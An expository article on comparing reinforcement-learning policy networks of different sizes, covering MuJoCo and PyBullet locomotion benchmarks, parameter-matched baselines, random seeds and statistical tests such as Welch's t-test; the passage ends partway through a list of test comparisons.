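# Comparing reinforcement-learning policies of different sizes: matched baselines, few random seeds and the variance of benchmark returns

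## Policy networks, simulated control tasks and random seeds

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In robotics-style problems, the agent controls a simulated body, such as a two-legged walker, and earns reward for moving it forward. A neural network called the policy maps the agent's observations to actions. Researchers regularly propose new designs for this network, usually supported by a table in which the new policy has a higher average score than a standard one. The two networks often differ in size, and the average often covers only about five training runs, although scores can vary widely between runs.

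The standard network, or baseline, is usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of fully connected layers. MLP-64 means an MLP with two hidden layers of 64 units each. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) uses it as the default policy in many of its experiments. A network's size here means its parameter count, the number of weights and biases that training adjusts.

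### How a policy learns

At each time step of training, the agent receives an observation, a list of numbers such as joint angles and velocities. The policy turns it into an action, a list with one torque for each motor. The simulator advances the physics by a small fraction of a second and returns a new observation and a reward. Periodically, the learning algorithm uses the recorded experience to adjust the policy's weights so that actions with good consequences become more likely. The adjusted policy then collects more experience. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting pose until the body falls or time runs out, and its return is the total reward collected.

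Most algorithms train a second network alongside the policy. This network, called the critic or value network, estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation or action, and the policy is then called the actor. *Improving Online Reinforcement Learning via Bidirectional Behavior Prior Distillation* (Gao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical training loop. The program acts, stores the experience in a memory, draws a small random sample of past steps (a minibatch), corrects the critic's estimates using the rewards received, and then shifts the actor towards actions that the critic values highly. Only the actor has to run after training, so parameter counts usually refer to the actor alone.

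An agent that always did what currently looked best would never find anything better, so many policies choose their actions partly at random. The common choice is a Gaussian policy. For an observation $s$ the network outputs a mean $\mu_i(s)$ for each motor $i$, and the agent applies

$$a_i = \mu_i(s) + \sigma_i\,\varepsilon_i,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution and $\sigma_i$ is a standard deviation that training adjusts along with everything else. In some implementations the network computes $\sigma_i$ from the observation; in others it is a single free parameter per motor. When $\sigma_i$ is large the agent explores widely, and when it shrinks the agent settles into one way of moving.

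Five algorithms recur in the comparisons:

- Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) makes actions more likely if they turned out better than the critic predicted, under a hard limit on how far one update may move the policy.
- Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) has the same aim but replaces the hard limit with a penalty or a clipped objective.
- Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG) trains a policy with no randomness of its own, adds noise during training, and moves the policy's actions towards those the critic values most.
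- Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) trains a Gaussian policy and pays it a bonus for staying random, so that exploration does not die out early.
- Evolution strategies need no critic: they perturb the policy's weights at random, score each perturbed copy by its return, and move the weights towards the better copies.

### The benchmark tasks

MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact) is a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move and collide. Researchers mostly use it through ready-made tasks in Gymnasium, a library that the Farama Foundation maintains. According to the foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, the tasks first appeared in 2016 and have been used in hundreds if not thousands of papers, but the robot models date from around 2012 and do not resemble real robots.

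The table describes the five tasks that matter most here in their current version, v5, following the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Ant* and *Humanoid* documentation. "Speed" is forward velocity in metres per second, and "effort" is the sum of the squared motor commands. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps.

| Task | Body | Observation size | Action size | Reward at each step | Ends early if |
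|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | flat two-legged runner | 17 | 6 | speed − 0.1 × effort | never |
| Hopper | flat single leg | 11 | 3 | 1 for staying up + speed − 0.001 × effort | torso sinks or tilts |
| Walker2d | flat two-legged walker | 17 | 6 | 1 for staying up + speed − 0.001 × effort | torso leaves its height range or tilts |
| Ant | four legs, three dimensions | 105 | 8 | 1 for staying up + speed − 0.5 × effort − contact cost | torso leaves its height range |
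| Humanoid | legs and arms, three dimensions | 348 | 17 | 5 for staying up + 1.25 × speed − 0.1 × effort − contact cost | torso leaves its height range |

The reward terms determine what a score means. In HalfCheetah nearly all the reward comes from speed, so a return of 8,000 over 1,000 steps corresponds to an average of a little over 8 metres per second. Humanoid gives a bonus for staying upright, which adds up to 5,000 over a full episode before any costs, even if the body goes nowhere. A return near 5,000 therefore does not by itself show that the humanoid walks. In *ClipUp*, a paper on evolution strategies, Toklu, Liskowski and Srivastava (2020) found that this bonus steered training towards policies that stand still to collect it, and they removed it.

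A task's version number also affects both scores and network size. In versions 2 to 4 of Walker2d, the left foot had more than twice the friction of the right, and version 5 makes them equal. Ant-v5 has 105 observations by default, while Ant-v4 has 27 because it leaves out 78 contact forces. Each extra observation adds one weight per unit in the first hidden layer, so an MLP-64 is considerably larger for Ant-v5 than for Ant-v4, though papers would use the same name for both.

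PyBullet is a Python package built on Bullet, an open-source physics engine. Its locomotion tasks, such as HalfCheetahBulletEnv and AntBulletEnv, differ from the MuJoCo tasks with similar names. They descend from Roboschool, a set of environments that OpenAI released as a free alternative when MuJoCo still required a paid licence. OpenAI retuned the tasks to produce more realistic motion. Walker2d moves more slowly, Ant is heavier so that it tends to keep two or more legs on the ground, and Humanoid is penalized for energy use, calculated as torque times angular velocity. PyBullet's guide describes the Roboschool tasks as harder than the MuJoCo ones.

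PyBullet and MuJoCo also differ in how many observation values they give the policy. A CodeProject tutorial lists 15 for PyBullet's Hopper, compared with 11 in MuJoCo. The weight counts that Toklu and colleagues report imply 44 for PyBullet's Humanoid, compared with 376 for the MuJoCo version they used. They solved the MuJoCo Humanoid with a linear policy, which has no hidden layer, and 200 perturbed copies per update. For PyBullet's Humanoid, they used a hidden layer of 64 units and at least 10,000 copies.

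A score from one simulator therefore can't be used to predict a score from the other. Gao and colleagues trained the same algorithms for two million steps in both MuJoCo and PyBullet. SAC averaged 8,672 on HalfCheetah in MuJoCo and 2,015 in PyBullet; on Walker2d it averaged 4,419 and 1,480. Rankings can also differ between simulators. NNAC, a method that guides the policy with good actions from similar past situations, beat SAC on HalfCheetah in MuJoCo by 12,429 to 8,672 but had no advantage in PyBullet (1,948 against 2,015). Good training settings don't necessarily transfer either. *A framework for reinforcement learning with autocorrelated actions* (2020) reports that the standard algorithms had to be tuned again for PyBullet because the known good settings were for MuJoCo.

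Results can differ even between tasks that run on the same physics engine. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) compared the Gym Hopper with the Hopper of the DeepMind Control Suite, which also runs on MuJoCo. The DeepMind version has an extra joint, a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and no early ending after a fall. Across 30 runs, SAC solved the Gym task but struggled with the DeepMind one, and two algorithms that matched or beat SAC on the Gym task earned no reward on the DeepMind one. A comparison of two policies is therefore always specific to a task, a simulator and a version.

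### What a seed changes

A run is one complete training of one policy from scratch. Computers generate "random" numbers from a starting value called the seed. Researchers get several independent runs by repeating the training with different seeds and everything else unchanged, so "five seeds" means five such runs.

The seed determines the network's initial weights, which the program draws at random before learning begins. It also determines the exploration noise, which is the $\varepsilon_i$ in the Gaussian policy or the random perturbations in an evolution strategy. The start states depend on the seed too, because all the Gymnasium MuJoCo tasks begin each episode from a slightly randomised pose, according to the Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* overview. In Hopper, the disturbance is no more than 0.005 on each position and velocity. Finally, the seed determines which past experience goes into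 each minibatch, and in what order.

These matter, even though none looks important alone, because a reinforcement learner generates its own data. Slightly different initial weights produce slightly different movements, which lead to different experience and so to different updates. In image classification, every run uses the same training images whatever the network does. A Hopper policy that finds a stable gait early will spend the rest of its training refining it, while an unlucky one may spend that time falling over.

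Many papers use the same list of seeds for every method, as Henderson and colleagues and Gao and colleagues did. This stops anyone from picking favourable seeds for one method, but it does not make the runs matched pairs when the networks differ in size. Seed 3, for example, gives a small MLP and a large one unrelated initial weights, because the program draws a different number of values for each. The two runs may have the same start states, but they have little else in common.

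### Runs and evaluation episodes

Researchers commonly score a policy by averaging its returns over several evaluation episodes, from which it does not learn. For SAC and DDPG, OpenAI's *Benchmarks for Spinning Up Implementations*, a set of reference results for a teaching library, pauses training every 10,000 steps and runs the current policy for ten episodes with exploration noise switched off. For PPO and TRPO, it instead averages the returns of the training episodes, which include the noise. This difference can shift the scores, so it helps to know which procedure a paper used.

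Either way, each run gives one number at each point in training, and the number of episodes averaged is easy to mistake for the number of runs. Suppose that a trained Hopper policy averages a return of 3,000 over 100 evaluation episodes. The episodes differ only in their start states, and perhaps in the action noise, and all use the same weights from one training run. Another 100 episodes would estimate this policy's expected return more precisely, but would give no information about the policy that another seed would have produced, which might have learned a gait that averages 2,000. A claim that one architecture is better than another is about what training usually produces, so all 100 episodes count as a single observation.

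An analysis of five runs of 100 episodes each might treat all 500 returns as independent. If most of the spread is between runs, the estimated uncertainty will then be about ten times too small. The sound procedure is to average the returns within each run first and then compare the five averages.

### Reading a result

Papers usually report the result as a single table cell, such as "2790 ± 62". Henderson and colleagues got this result by training an MLP-64 policy with PPO on the MuJoCo Hopper. They ran five seeds of two million steps each and took the returns of the last 100 episodes of each run. The 2,790 is the mean over the five runs, and the 62 is the standard error (SE), a measure of the uncertainty of that mean.

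Other papers use ± for something other than the SE. Gao and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval (CI), a range built to cover the true mean in 95% of repetitions. Many others give the standard deviation (SD), the spread of the scores between runs. The five Hopper runs reported as 2790 ± 62 with an SE would be 2790 ± 139 with an SD, since the SD is the SE times the square root of the number of runs, and about 2790 ± 172 with a conventional 95% CI. Shaded bands around learning curves have the same ambiguity. They show an SD in OpenAI's benchmark and a 95% CI in the paper by Gao and colleagues. If a paper does not define its ±, a reader cannot tell whether 62 is an SD or an SE, and the scores of five runs would be more than twice as spread out if it is an SE.

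A second cell beside the first might contain 3100 ± 80, for a new policy network with three times as many parameters as the MLP-64. The new network appears better by 310 points. Before crediting its design with the gain, we need to know whether an ordinary MLP with as many parameters would have done just as well, and whether there are enough runs to distinguish a real difference from chance variation between seeds.

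## How to match parameter counts, and what a match controls

It takes only a little algebra to build an ordinary MLP with as many parameters as a new policy, but it is harder to decide whether that MLP is a fair baseline.

### Counting the parameters of an MLP

A fully connected layer with $a$ inputs and $b$ outputs has $ab$ weights and $b$ biases. An MLP policy with $n$ observation values, $m$ motors and two hidden layers of width $h$ has three such layers, whose sizes add up to

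$$(nh + h) + (h^2 + h) + (hm + m) = h^2 + (n + m + 2)h + m.$$

HalfCheetah has $n = 17$ and $m = 6$, so an MLP-64 has 4,096 + 25 × 64 + 6 = 5,702 parameters.

Suppose a new policy adds a linear controller to a small MLP, a design introduced in *Structured Control Nets for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Srouji, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2018). The linear controller has 17 × 6 weights and 6 biases, or 108 parameters. The MLP has two hidden layers of width 16 and no output biases, because the linear controller already supplies them, so it has 288 + 272 + 96 = 656 parameters. The whole policy has 764 parameters, 13% of the MLP-64's total.

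To find the plain MLP of the same size, set the formula equal to 764:

$$h^2 + 25h + 6 = 764 \quad\Rightarrow\quad h = \frac{-25 + \sqrt{25^2 + 4 \times 758}}{2} \approx 17.7.$$

A baseline of width 17 has 720 parameters, and one of width 18 has 780. Width 18 is closer to the new policy's size. It also makes the baseline 2% larger than the new policy, so if the new policy wins, the win can't be credited to having more parameters.

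The baseline width that matches a policy's parameter count changes with the task, so no single width works across a whole benchmark. Humanoid-v5 has 348 observation values and 17 motors, which gives an MLP-64 27,601 parameters. About 81% of them are weights connecting the observations to the first hidden layer, compared with 19% on HalfCheetah. The linear controller also grows, to 5,916 weights, because it needs one for every pair of observation and motor. The structured policy with a width-16 MLP has 12,061 parameters on Humanoid, which is 44% of the MLP-64, up from 13% on HalfCheetah. The closest plain MLP has width 30 (11,927 parameters). The extra observations in Ant-v5 alone take an MLP-64 from 6,472 parameters to 11,464.

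The same formula covers other parts of an agent. *PAMD* (2026), a paper on learning control from images, compares two networks that estimate how far apart two situations are. The structured network has two hidden layers of 128 units and 193,915 parameters, most of them in an output layer that produces 1,275 numbers. The plain network takes the same 100 inputs but produces a single number. The paper reports that the parameter counts match to within 126. The formula gives that difference if the plain network's hidden layers are 392 units wide, so the totals nearly match even though its hidden layers are about three times as wide.

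### Four ways to choose the baseline

The simplest comparison keeps the baseline as published. Srouji and colleagues tested their 764-parameter policy against the MLP-64 and changed only the network, leaving every training setting at the default of a public code library. This tests whether someone who now uses the standard network would do better by switching. If the smaller policy does better, extra capacity can't be the reason. But its structure may not be the reason either, because a plain MLP with 780 parameters might have done just as well on a task that didn't need the MLP-64's 5,702.

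Shrinking the baseline to the new policy's parameter count tests whether the arrangement of the parameters matters when their number is held fixed. Here the MLP-18 replaces the MLP-64 as the baseline, so both policies have about 770 parameters.

When the new policy is larger than the standard one, the natural control is an enlarged baseline. In *PRISM*, Lee and Yu (2026) replaced the first layer of an MLP with one that also multiplies learned features together, which raised the actor from 0.926 million to 1.321 million parameters. They then widened the plain MLP to the same size to check whether extra parameters alone would produce the gain. The control need not match exactly. For another robot policy, they compared their 32-million-parameter design with a baseline enlarged to 49 million, which is a harder test for the new design as long as the larger network trains properly.

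An experimenter can also resize the new policy to match the standard one. Tavakoli, Fatemi and Kormushev (2020), in *Learning to Represent Action Values as a Hypergraph on the Action Vertices*, did this with an agent for Atari games. The standard network ends in a hidden layer of 512 units, which they replaced with seven parallel layers of 74 units, 518 in total. This is the easiest way to get a match while keeping the baseline's published size and the settings that suit it, but it can't support a claim that the new policy is small.

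The most informative design trains both architectures at several sizes. Srouji and colleagues trained each with hidden widths of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. The table gives the parameter counts calculated from the formula for the current versions of two tasks.

| Hidden width | HalfCheetah, MLP | HalfCheetah, MLP + linear | Humanoid, MLP | Humanoid, MLP + linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 122 | 224 | 1,501 | 7,417 |
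| 8 | 270 | 372 | 3,017 | 8,933 |
| 16 | 662 | 764 | 6,145 | 12,061 |
| 32 | 1,830 | 1,932 | 12,785 | 18,701 |
| 64 | 5,702 | 5,804 | 27,601 | 33,517 |

The linear part of a structured policy has the same number of parameters at every hidden width. On Humanoid, a structured policy of width 4 has more parameters than a plain MLP of width 16. The horizontal axis of a return plot should therefore show parameter count, because plotting against hidden width would make the structured policy look much smaller than it is.

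Comparing the best size of each architecture in a sweep shows which one wins when the user is free to choose the size, though the best of several noisy means tends to overestimate the true mean. Comparing the whole curves shows at which budgets one architecture is ahead, and whether an advantage holds at only one size. A sweep of five widths, two architectures and five seeds takes 50 runs per task, compared with 10 for a single pair.

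### Is a shrunk baseline a fair one?

Shrinking the baseline makes most sense when hardware limits the size of the network. *Efficiently Learning Small Policies for Locomotion and Manipulation* (Hegde and Sukhatme, 2022) gives the example of the Crazyflie 2.0, a small drone with 192 kilobytes of memory. At four bytes per parameter, an MLP-256 with HalfCheetah's inputs and outputs takes 288 kilobytes and would not fit, so a designer needs to know which small network is best. An MLP-64 takes only 23 kilobytes, however, so memory alone would not force anyone down to 764 parameters. Even without a hardware limit, shrinking the baseline allows different structures to be compared at the same parameter count.

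Researchers chose the usual training settings by trying them on networks of the usual size, so those settings may not suit a network with a seventh of the parameters. A difference in returns may therefore reflect the settings as well as the size.

The most obvious possible confounder is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I* (Xu, Li and Lu, 2026) describes the best learning rate for common optimisers as strongly dependent on width, so a value that suits 512 hidden units can make training diverge or slow down at 2,048. Its experiments train language models. However, *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) reports that the best rate falls with width in some set-ups and stays the same in others.

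The closest evidence from reinforcement learning is milder. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, varied the size of the critic in algorithms built on SAC. The best learning rate fell as the critic grew (correlation −0.75), but the default of 0.0003 remained adequate at every size they tried. Training needed only 3 or 4% more data at rates between two-thirds and one and a half times the best one, but 35% more at rates between half and two-thirds of the best.

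Fu and colleagues' fitted curves allow a rough calculation for the HalfCheetah example. On two tasks, the best rate was proportional to the critic's parameter count raised to the power −0.31 and −0.25. If the same held for an actor, going from 5,702 parameters to 780 would raise the best rate by a factor of 1.6 to 1.9, and a baseline left at the old rate would need about a third more data. This is only an illustration, because their smallest networks were critics with over a hundred times as many parameters as the MLP-18.

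Batch size, the number of past steps in each minibatch, mattered more. Fu and colleagues found that small critics did best with small batches and large critics with large ones. A critic learns from targets that it partly generates, and a small critic produces poor targets. A larger batch makes each update follow those targets more closely, which makes the critic worse on experience it has not trained on. A tenfold change in batch size changed the amount of data needed by up to 52%.

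The most direct evidence comes from *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro, 2025), which cut SAC's actor to 32%, 5% and 1% of its usual weights and left the critics and all settings unchanged. Returns fell, mostly because the small actors collected worse data and not because they lacked capacity. A full-size actor trained on a small actor's experience also did worse. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates to avoid overestimating actions. With a small actor, this rule made the critics undervalue actions, which made the actor's behaviour less varied and its experience poorer. Using the average or the higher estimate instead recovered much of the lost return. A shrunk baseline at default settings can therefore score worse because of a rule that suits larger actors, and a reader would wrongly attribute the result to the MLP's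 structure.

In principle, unsuitable default settings can handicap a new policy with 764 parameters as well as the baseline. Srouji and colleagues used the defaults for both networks, so neither benefited from tuning. The comparison favors the new policy when researchers develop it by trial and error at its own size and then train the baseline only once. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a baseline as an experimental control and says researchers should tune it with at least as much care and compute as the new method, and state the tuning budget.

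One reply to the objection is to retune at each size, but doing this thoroughly takes many runs. For a single task, Fu and colleagues crossed four critic widths with four update frequencies and at least four batch sizes, and ran at least five seeds of each combination. That is at least 320 runs with the learning rate held fixed, and they had enough compute for the full grid on only 4 of their 17 tasks. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) calls a sweep of general settings such as width for every algorithm "untenable" and recommends default widths instead, but still leaves researchers to tune the learning rate. Searching over the learning rate alone is feasible for small networks. With four rates and five seeds, it takes 20 runs per task for the shrunk baseline and 20 for the new policy, plus fresh runs for the final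 comparison.

The reply that needs less compute is to report the default baseline next to the shrunk one, which adds five runs per task. If the new policy beats both, the shrunk MLP's unsuitable settings can't explain the new policy's win over the default. If it beats only the shrunk MLP, the gain may come from the structure or from the settings, and only retuning can show which.

The enlarged baseline may also need retuning, since a wider network may need a lower learning rate. Lee and Yu's control had 43% more parameters than the original, a modest change. The case for retuning is stronger in *PAMD*, where the plain network was three times as wide as the network it was compared with and used the same learning rate.

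### What to count

The parameter count of a SAC agent on HalfCheetah depends heavily on the counting rule. For its MLP-256 actor, the formula gives 71,942 parameters, the figure that Hegde and Sukhatme report. But their policy outputs both a mean and a spread for each motor, which doubles the output layer and brings the actor to 73,484. SAC also trains two critics with 72,193 parameters each, which brings the total to 217,870. Including the slowly updated copy it keeps of each critic, the agent stores 362,256 numbers during training.

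A parameter count should include only the actor if the claim is about deployment, and the critics as well if it is about the resources used in training. Including the critics can hide a change in the actor's size, since shrinking the actor to almost nothing would reduce the total of 217,870 parameters by only a third. *Honey, I Shrunk The Actor* (2021) lists actor and critic sizes separately for each task, which avoids this problem.

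The spread of a Gaussian policy has a smaller effect on the count. If it is one free number per motor, it adds 6 parameters to each policy on HalfCheetah. If the network computes it, it adds $m(h + 1)$ parameters, which is 114 for an MLP-18 and 390 for an MLP-64. A 764-parameter policy that leaves out the spread parameters looks 15% smaller than an MLP-18 that includes them.

Some agents share their first layers between actor and critic. The shared layers have to run on the robot, so they count towards the actor's parameters. Sharing makes matching less clean, because widening these layers also gives the critic more capacity, and a better critic can raise returns by itself. Using separate networks, with identical critics in both arms, avoids this problem.

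A policy may also contain numbers that gradient updates don't change, such as a frozen random layer or the running mean and variance that many implementations use to rescale each observation. The mean and variance take 34 numbers on HalfCheetah and 696 on Humanoid. Such numbers add to memory and computation but not to the trainable parameter count. They cancel out in the comparison if both policies have them, and otherwise should be reported separately.

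### Why equal counts do not make equal networks

In a plain feed-forward policy, the parameter count is a good guide to computation because the network uses each weight once per action. The 764-parameter policy needs 726 multiplications and the MLP-18 needs 738. The parameter count is no longer a good guide when a design reuses weights or skips some of them.

*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) collects such failures. One example is an image classifier that cuts a picture into patches and processes every patch with the same weights. With patches of 8 × 8 pixels it has 86.5 million parameters and takes 7.17 milliseconds per image. With 64 × 64 patches it has 95.3 million parameters and takes 0.11 milliseconds, so the larger network is about 65 times faster. A parameter match also understates the strengths of designs that route each input through only part of the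 network, because they have many parameters but use little computation.

Matching computation instead of parameters can also mislead. Dehghani and colleagues describe a language-model comparison in which the researchers shrank the baseline until its computation equalled the new model's. The baseline then had 20 million parameters and 6 layers, while the new model had 425 million parameters and 40 layers. Dehghani and colleagues advise reporting every efficiency measure and, where no single match is fair, showing several matches.

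More recent work in reinforcement learning treats parameters and computation as separate quantities. In *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) built a policy that applies the same small block of weights repeatedly, so more repetitions add computation but no parameters. Over five seeds, they compared ten repetitions with an MLP that had a similar number of parameters, and with a deep residual network, whose layers add to their input rather than replace it, that had the same effective depth. In one box-moving puzzle, the repeated block reached a success rate of 99.6%, the deep network 98.8% and the MLP 34.1%. In a harder puzzle with light switches, the rates were 72.3%, 0.3% and 1.6%, in the same order.

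If the parameter-matched MLP had been the only baseline, the new structure would have seemed responsible for both wins. But on the box puzzle, a conventional deep network with enough computation did about as well, although it had some 3 million parameters against 500,000. On the light-switch puzzle, the deep network also failed, so the structure is the better explanation there.

Latency, the time to produce one action, depends on depth as well as the number of multiplications, because layers run one after another while units within a layer can run in parallel. Depth and width also add parameters at very different rates. In *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), going from the smallest to the largest depth at the smallest width raises the count from 2.39 to 4.50 million, while going from the smallest to the largest width at the smallest depth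 raises it to 27.70 million. A shallow, wide baseline and a deep, narrow policy can therefore have the same number of parameters but different response times. Training memory can also differ, because a network that reuses its weights still has to store the intermediate results of every pass.

Expressive power, the range of behaviours a network can represent, is the hardest to match. On HalfCheetah, Hegde and Sukhatme trained SAC actors of several shapes over five seeds. An actor with hidden layers of 16, 8, 32 and 8 units (1,030 parameters) did significantly better than one with layers of 40 and 20 units (1,666 parameters). Removing layers can even increase the total parameter count, as it did when Mastikhina and colleagues tried to weaken an image-based actor this way.

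Hegde and Sukhatme looked for a better measure of capacity and adapted one called the lossless memory dimension. It is the largest number of randomly placed data points for which a network can reproduce every possible labelling. For an MLP with hidden layers of $l_1, \dots, l_k$ units, their algorithm computes

$$D = (n + 2)\,l_1 + \sum_{j=2}^{k} \min(l_1, \dots, l_j) + \min(l_1, \dots, l_k, m).$$

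The first layer contributes most of the parameters, and a narrow layer limits what every later layer can add. On HalfCheetah, an MLP-64 has $D$ = 19 × 64 + 64 + 6 = 1,286 parameters, and an MLP-18 has 366.

To test the measure, they trained one large network to generate the weights for 4,680 different MLP shapes. On Hopper, the returns of these policies did not correlate significantly with parameter count, but they peaked once $D$ passed a threshold. They then set 5,000 random limits on the parameter count and, under each limit, compared the shape with the most parameters to the shape with the highest $D$. Choosing by $D$ gave 95% of the best available return on Humanoid, against 89% for choosing by size, and 98% against 96% on HalfCheetah. On Walker2d the two rules tied at 90%.

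These gains are modest, and $D$ ranks the two actors in the paper's opening example in the wrong order. It gives 786 for the actor with layers of 40 and 20 units and 334 for the one with layers of 16, 8, 32 and 8, although the second performed better. $D$ also applies only to plain MLPs, so it can't be used to compare the capacity of a linear controller beside a width-16 MLP with that of an MLP-18. Dehghani and colleagues called comparing capacity across architectures an open research problem.

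## What a mean and standard deviation over five seeds can show

Training a policy and its baseline with five seeds each gives ten returns, one per run. The results table reduces these to a mean and standard deviation for each policy. The five returns per policy are a small sample of those that all possible seeds would give.

### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the returns of $n$ runs, each already averaged over that run's evaluation episodes. Their mean and SD are

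$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x})^2}.$$

More runs give a better estimate of the SD but do not make it smaller. The SE, $s/\sqrt{n}$, does shrink as runs accumulate. A 95% CI extends a multiple of the SE to either side of the mean:

$$\bar{x} \pm t_n \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The multiplier $t_n$ is about 1.96 for hundreds of runs but has to be larger for a few, because $s$ is then a rough estimate and is sometimes much too small. If the returns are roughly bell-shaped, Student's t-distribution gives the right value, which is 4.303 for three runs, 2.776 for five and 2.262 for ten.

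Dividing the multiplier by $\sqrt{n}$ expresses the interval in SDs. For five runs, 2.776 / 2.236 = 1.24, so the 95% interval is the mean ± 1.24 SD. For ten runs it is ± 0.72 SD. Learning-curve plots usually shade ±1 SD. The 95% interval is about a quarter wider than that band with five runs, and narrower than it with ten.

Researchers often compute a 95% confidence interval as the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors (SE), whatever the number of runs. With five runs, that interval contains the true mean only 88% of the time, and an error bar of one SE contains it 63% of the time. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) advise against SE bars for this reason and recommend choosing a confidence level and drawing the corresponding interval.

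The 95% interval of 2,790 ± 172 for PPO on Hopper is for the mean over all possible seeds. Someone who plans to train the policy once needs the 95% range for a single new run, which is the mean ± $2.776\sqrt{1 + 1/5}$ SDs, or ± 3.04 SDs. On Hopper, that range is about 2,370 to 3,210.

The SD of five runs is very uncertain. If returns follow a normal distribution, the true SD can plausibly lie anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. Papers sometimes claim that a new policy trains more stably because its SD is smaller, but with five runs each, one SD must be about 3.1 times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. NumPy's standard-deviation function divides by $n$ instead of $n - 1$ by default, which makes a five-run SD 11% smaller. The 95% interval for the mean is then ± 1.39 times the printed SD.

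All these figures assume that returns are normally distributed, but in reinforcement learning they often aren't. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 agents with DQN, a standard algorithm for tasks with a few discrete actions, on the small task Mountain Car. Most agents ended with a return near −450 and a minority near −250, so the mean of about −425 was typical of neither group.

Rare failures are a worse problem, because a small sample can miss them entirely. On another small task, PuddleWorld, about 5% of DQN runs scored very badly. The probability that a sample contains no such run is $0.95^{10}$, or 60%, for ten runs and 77% for five. A researcher with such a sample overestimates the mean, underestimates the spread, and can't recover the failure rate from those runs with any formula.

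Printing all five scores takes one line and shows a cluster of scores or a single failed run that a mean and SD would hide. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) recommends plotting every learning curve when there are fewer than about ten.

### Welch's test

To compare two policies, a researcher needs the uncertainty of the difference between their means. Welch's t-test divides the difference by its standard error:

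$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1^2}{n_1} + \dfrac{s_2^2}{n_2}}}.$$

It then compares $t$ with a t-distribution whose shape depends on a number called the degrees of freedom,

$$\nu \approx \frac{\left(s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2\right)^2}{\dfrac{(s_1^2/n_1)^2}{n_1 - 1} + \dfrac{(s_2^2/n_2)^2}{n_2 - 1}}.$$

The t-test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two policies had the same true mean. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. Welch's version doesn't assume, as the older t-test does, that both policies have the same SD, so it suits architectures that may differ in reliability as well as in average return.

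A recent example comes from Peng, Gordon and Brantley (2026), in *Policy as Data*, who trained PPO on Ant-v5 with ten seeds at each of two widths. The policy with hidden layers of 64 units scored 1855 ± 519 and the one with 128 units scored 1260 ± 441, where ± is the SD. The means differ by 595, and the standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{519^2}{10} + \frac{441^2}{10}} \approx 215.$$

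This gives $t$ = 595 / 215 ≈ 2.8. With about 17.5 degrees of freedom, the threshold for significance at 5% is 2.1, so the difference is significant, with a p-value of about 0.013. A 95% interval for the difference runs from about 140 to 1,050 points in favour of the narrower network. If the printed SDs were computed by dividing by $n$ instead of $n - 1$, $t$ would be 2.6 and the difference would still be significant.

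Suppose the same means and SDs had come from five seeds. The standard error of the difference rises to 305, $t$ falls to 1.95, and the threshold rises to 2.3 because there are only about 7.8 degrees of freedom. The p-value is about 0.09 and the interval runs from −110 to 1,300. A results table therefore has to state the number of runs, since the same entry can support a conclusion at ten seeds but not at five.

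Checking whether two error bars overlap is a poor substitute for the test. At ten seeds, the 95% intervals for the two Ant means are 1,484 to 2,226 and 945 to 1,575. They overlap by about 90 points, although the difference is significant. Patterson and colleagues also say that intervals that don't overlap are good evidence of a difference, but that overlapping intervals do not show there is none.

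In the invented Hopper comparison, a larger policy scores 3100 ± 80 and the MLP-64 scores 2790 ± 62. If both ± values are standard errors from five runs, the same test gives $t$ = 3.1 and a p-value of about 0.02, so chance variation between seeds is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

### Identical algorithms with significantly different scores

With a 5% significance threshold, about one comparison in twenty between equally good policies will look significant. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) give an example in *How Many Random Seeds?*. They ran the same implementation of DDPG with the same settings on HalfCheetah in two sets of five seeds, and first presented the sets as two different algorithms. They scored every run by its last 100 evaluation episodes. One set's learning curve lay well above the other's, Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.031, and a 95% interval for the difference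 ran from 259 to 1,564 points, although only the seeds differed.

To estimate how often this happens, Colas and colleagues took 42 runs of a single DDPG variant and repeatedly drew two groups of $N$ from them. Since every run came from the same algorithm, every significant difference was a false positive. With five runs per group, Welch's test gave false positives somewhat more often than the intended 5% of the time. The bootstrap, the interval method that had produced the range from 259 to 1,564, gave them about 10% of the time.

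In their 2019 guide, Colas and colleagues extended the check to six tests. They drew samples from normal, skewed and two-peaked distributions, and from 192 real runs each of SAC and TD3 (a successor to DDPG) on HalfCheetah. They set the true difference to zero and counted how often each test falsely detected a difference.

- The ordinary t-test and Welch's test held up best, with Welch's rate always a little lower. When one of the distributions was lopsided, both could still reach about 10%, even with many runs.
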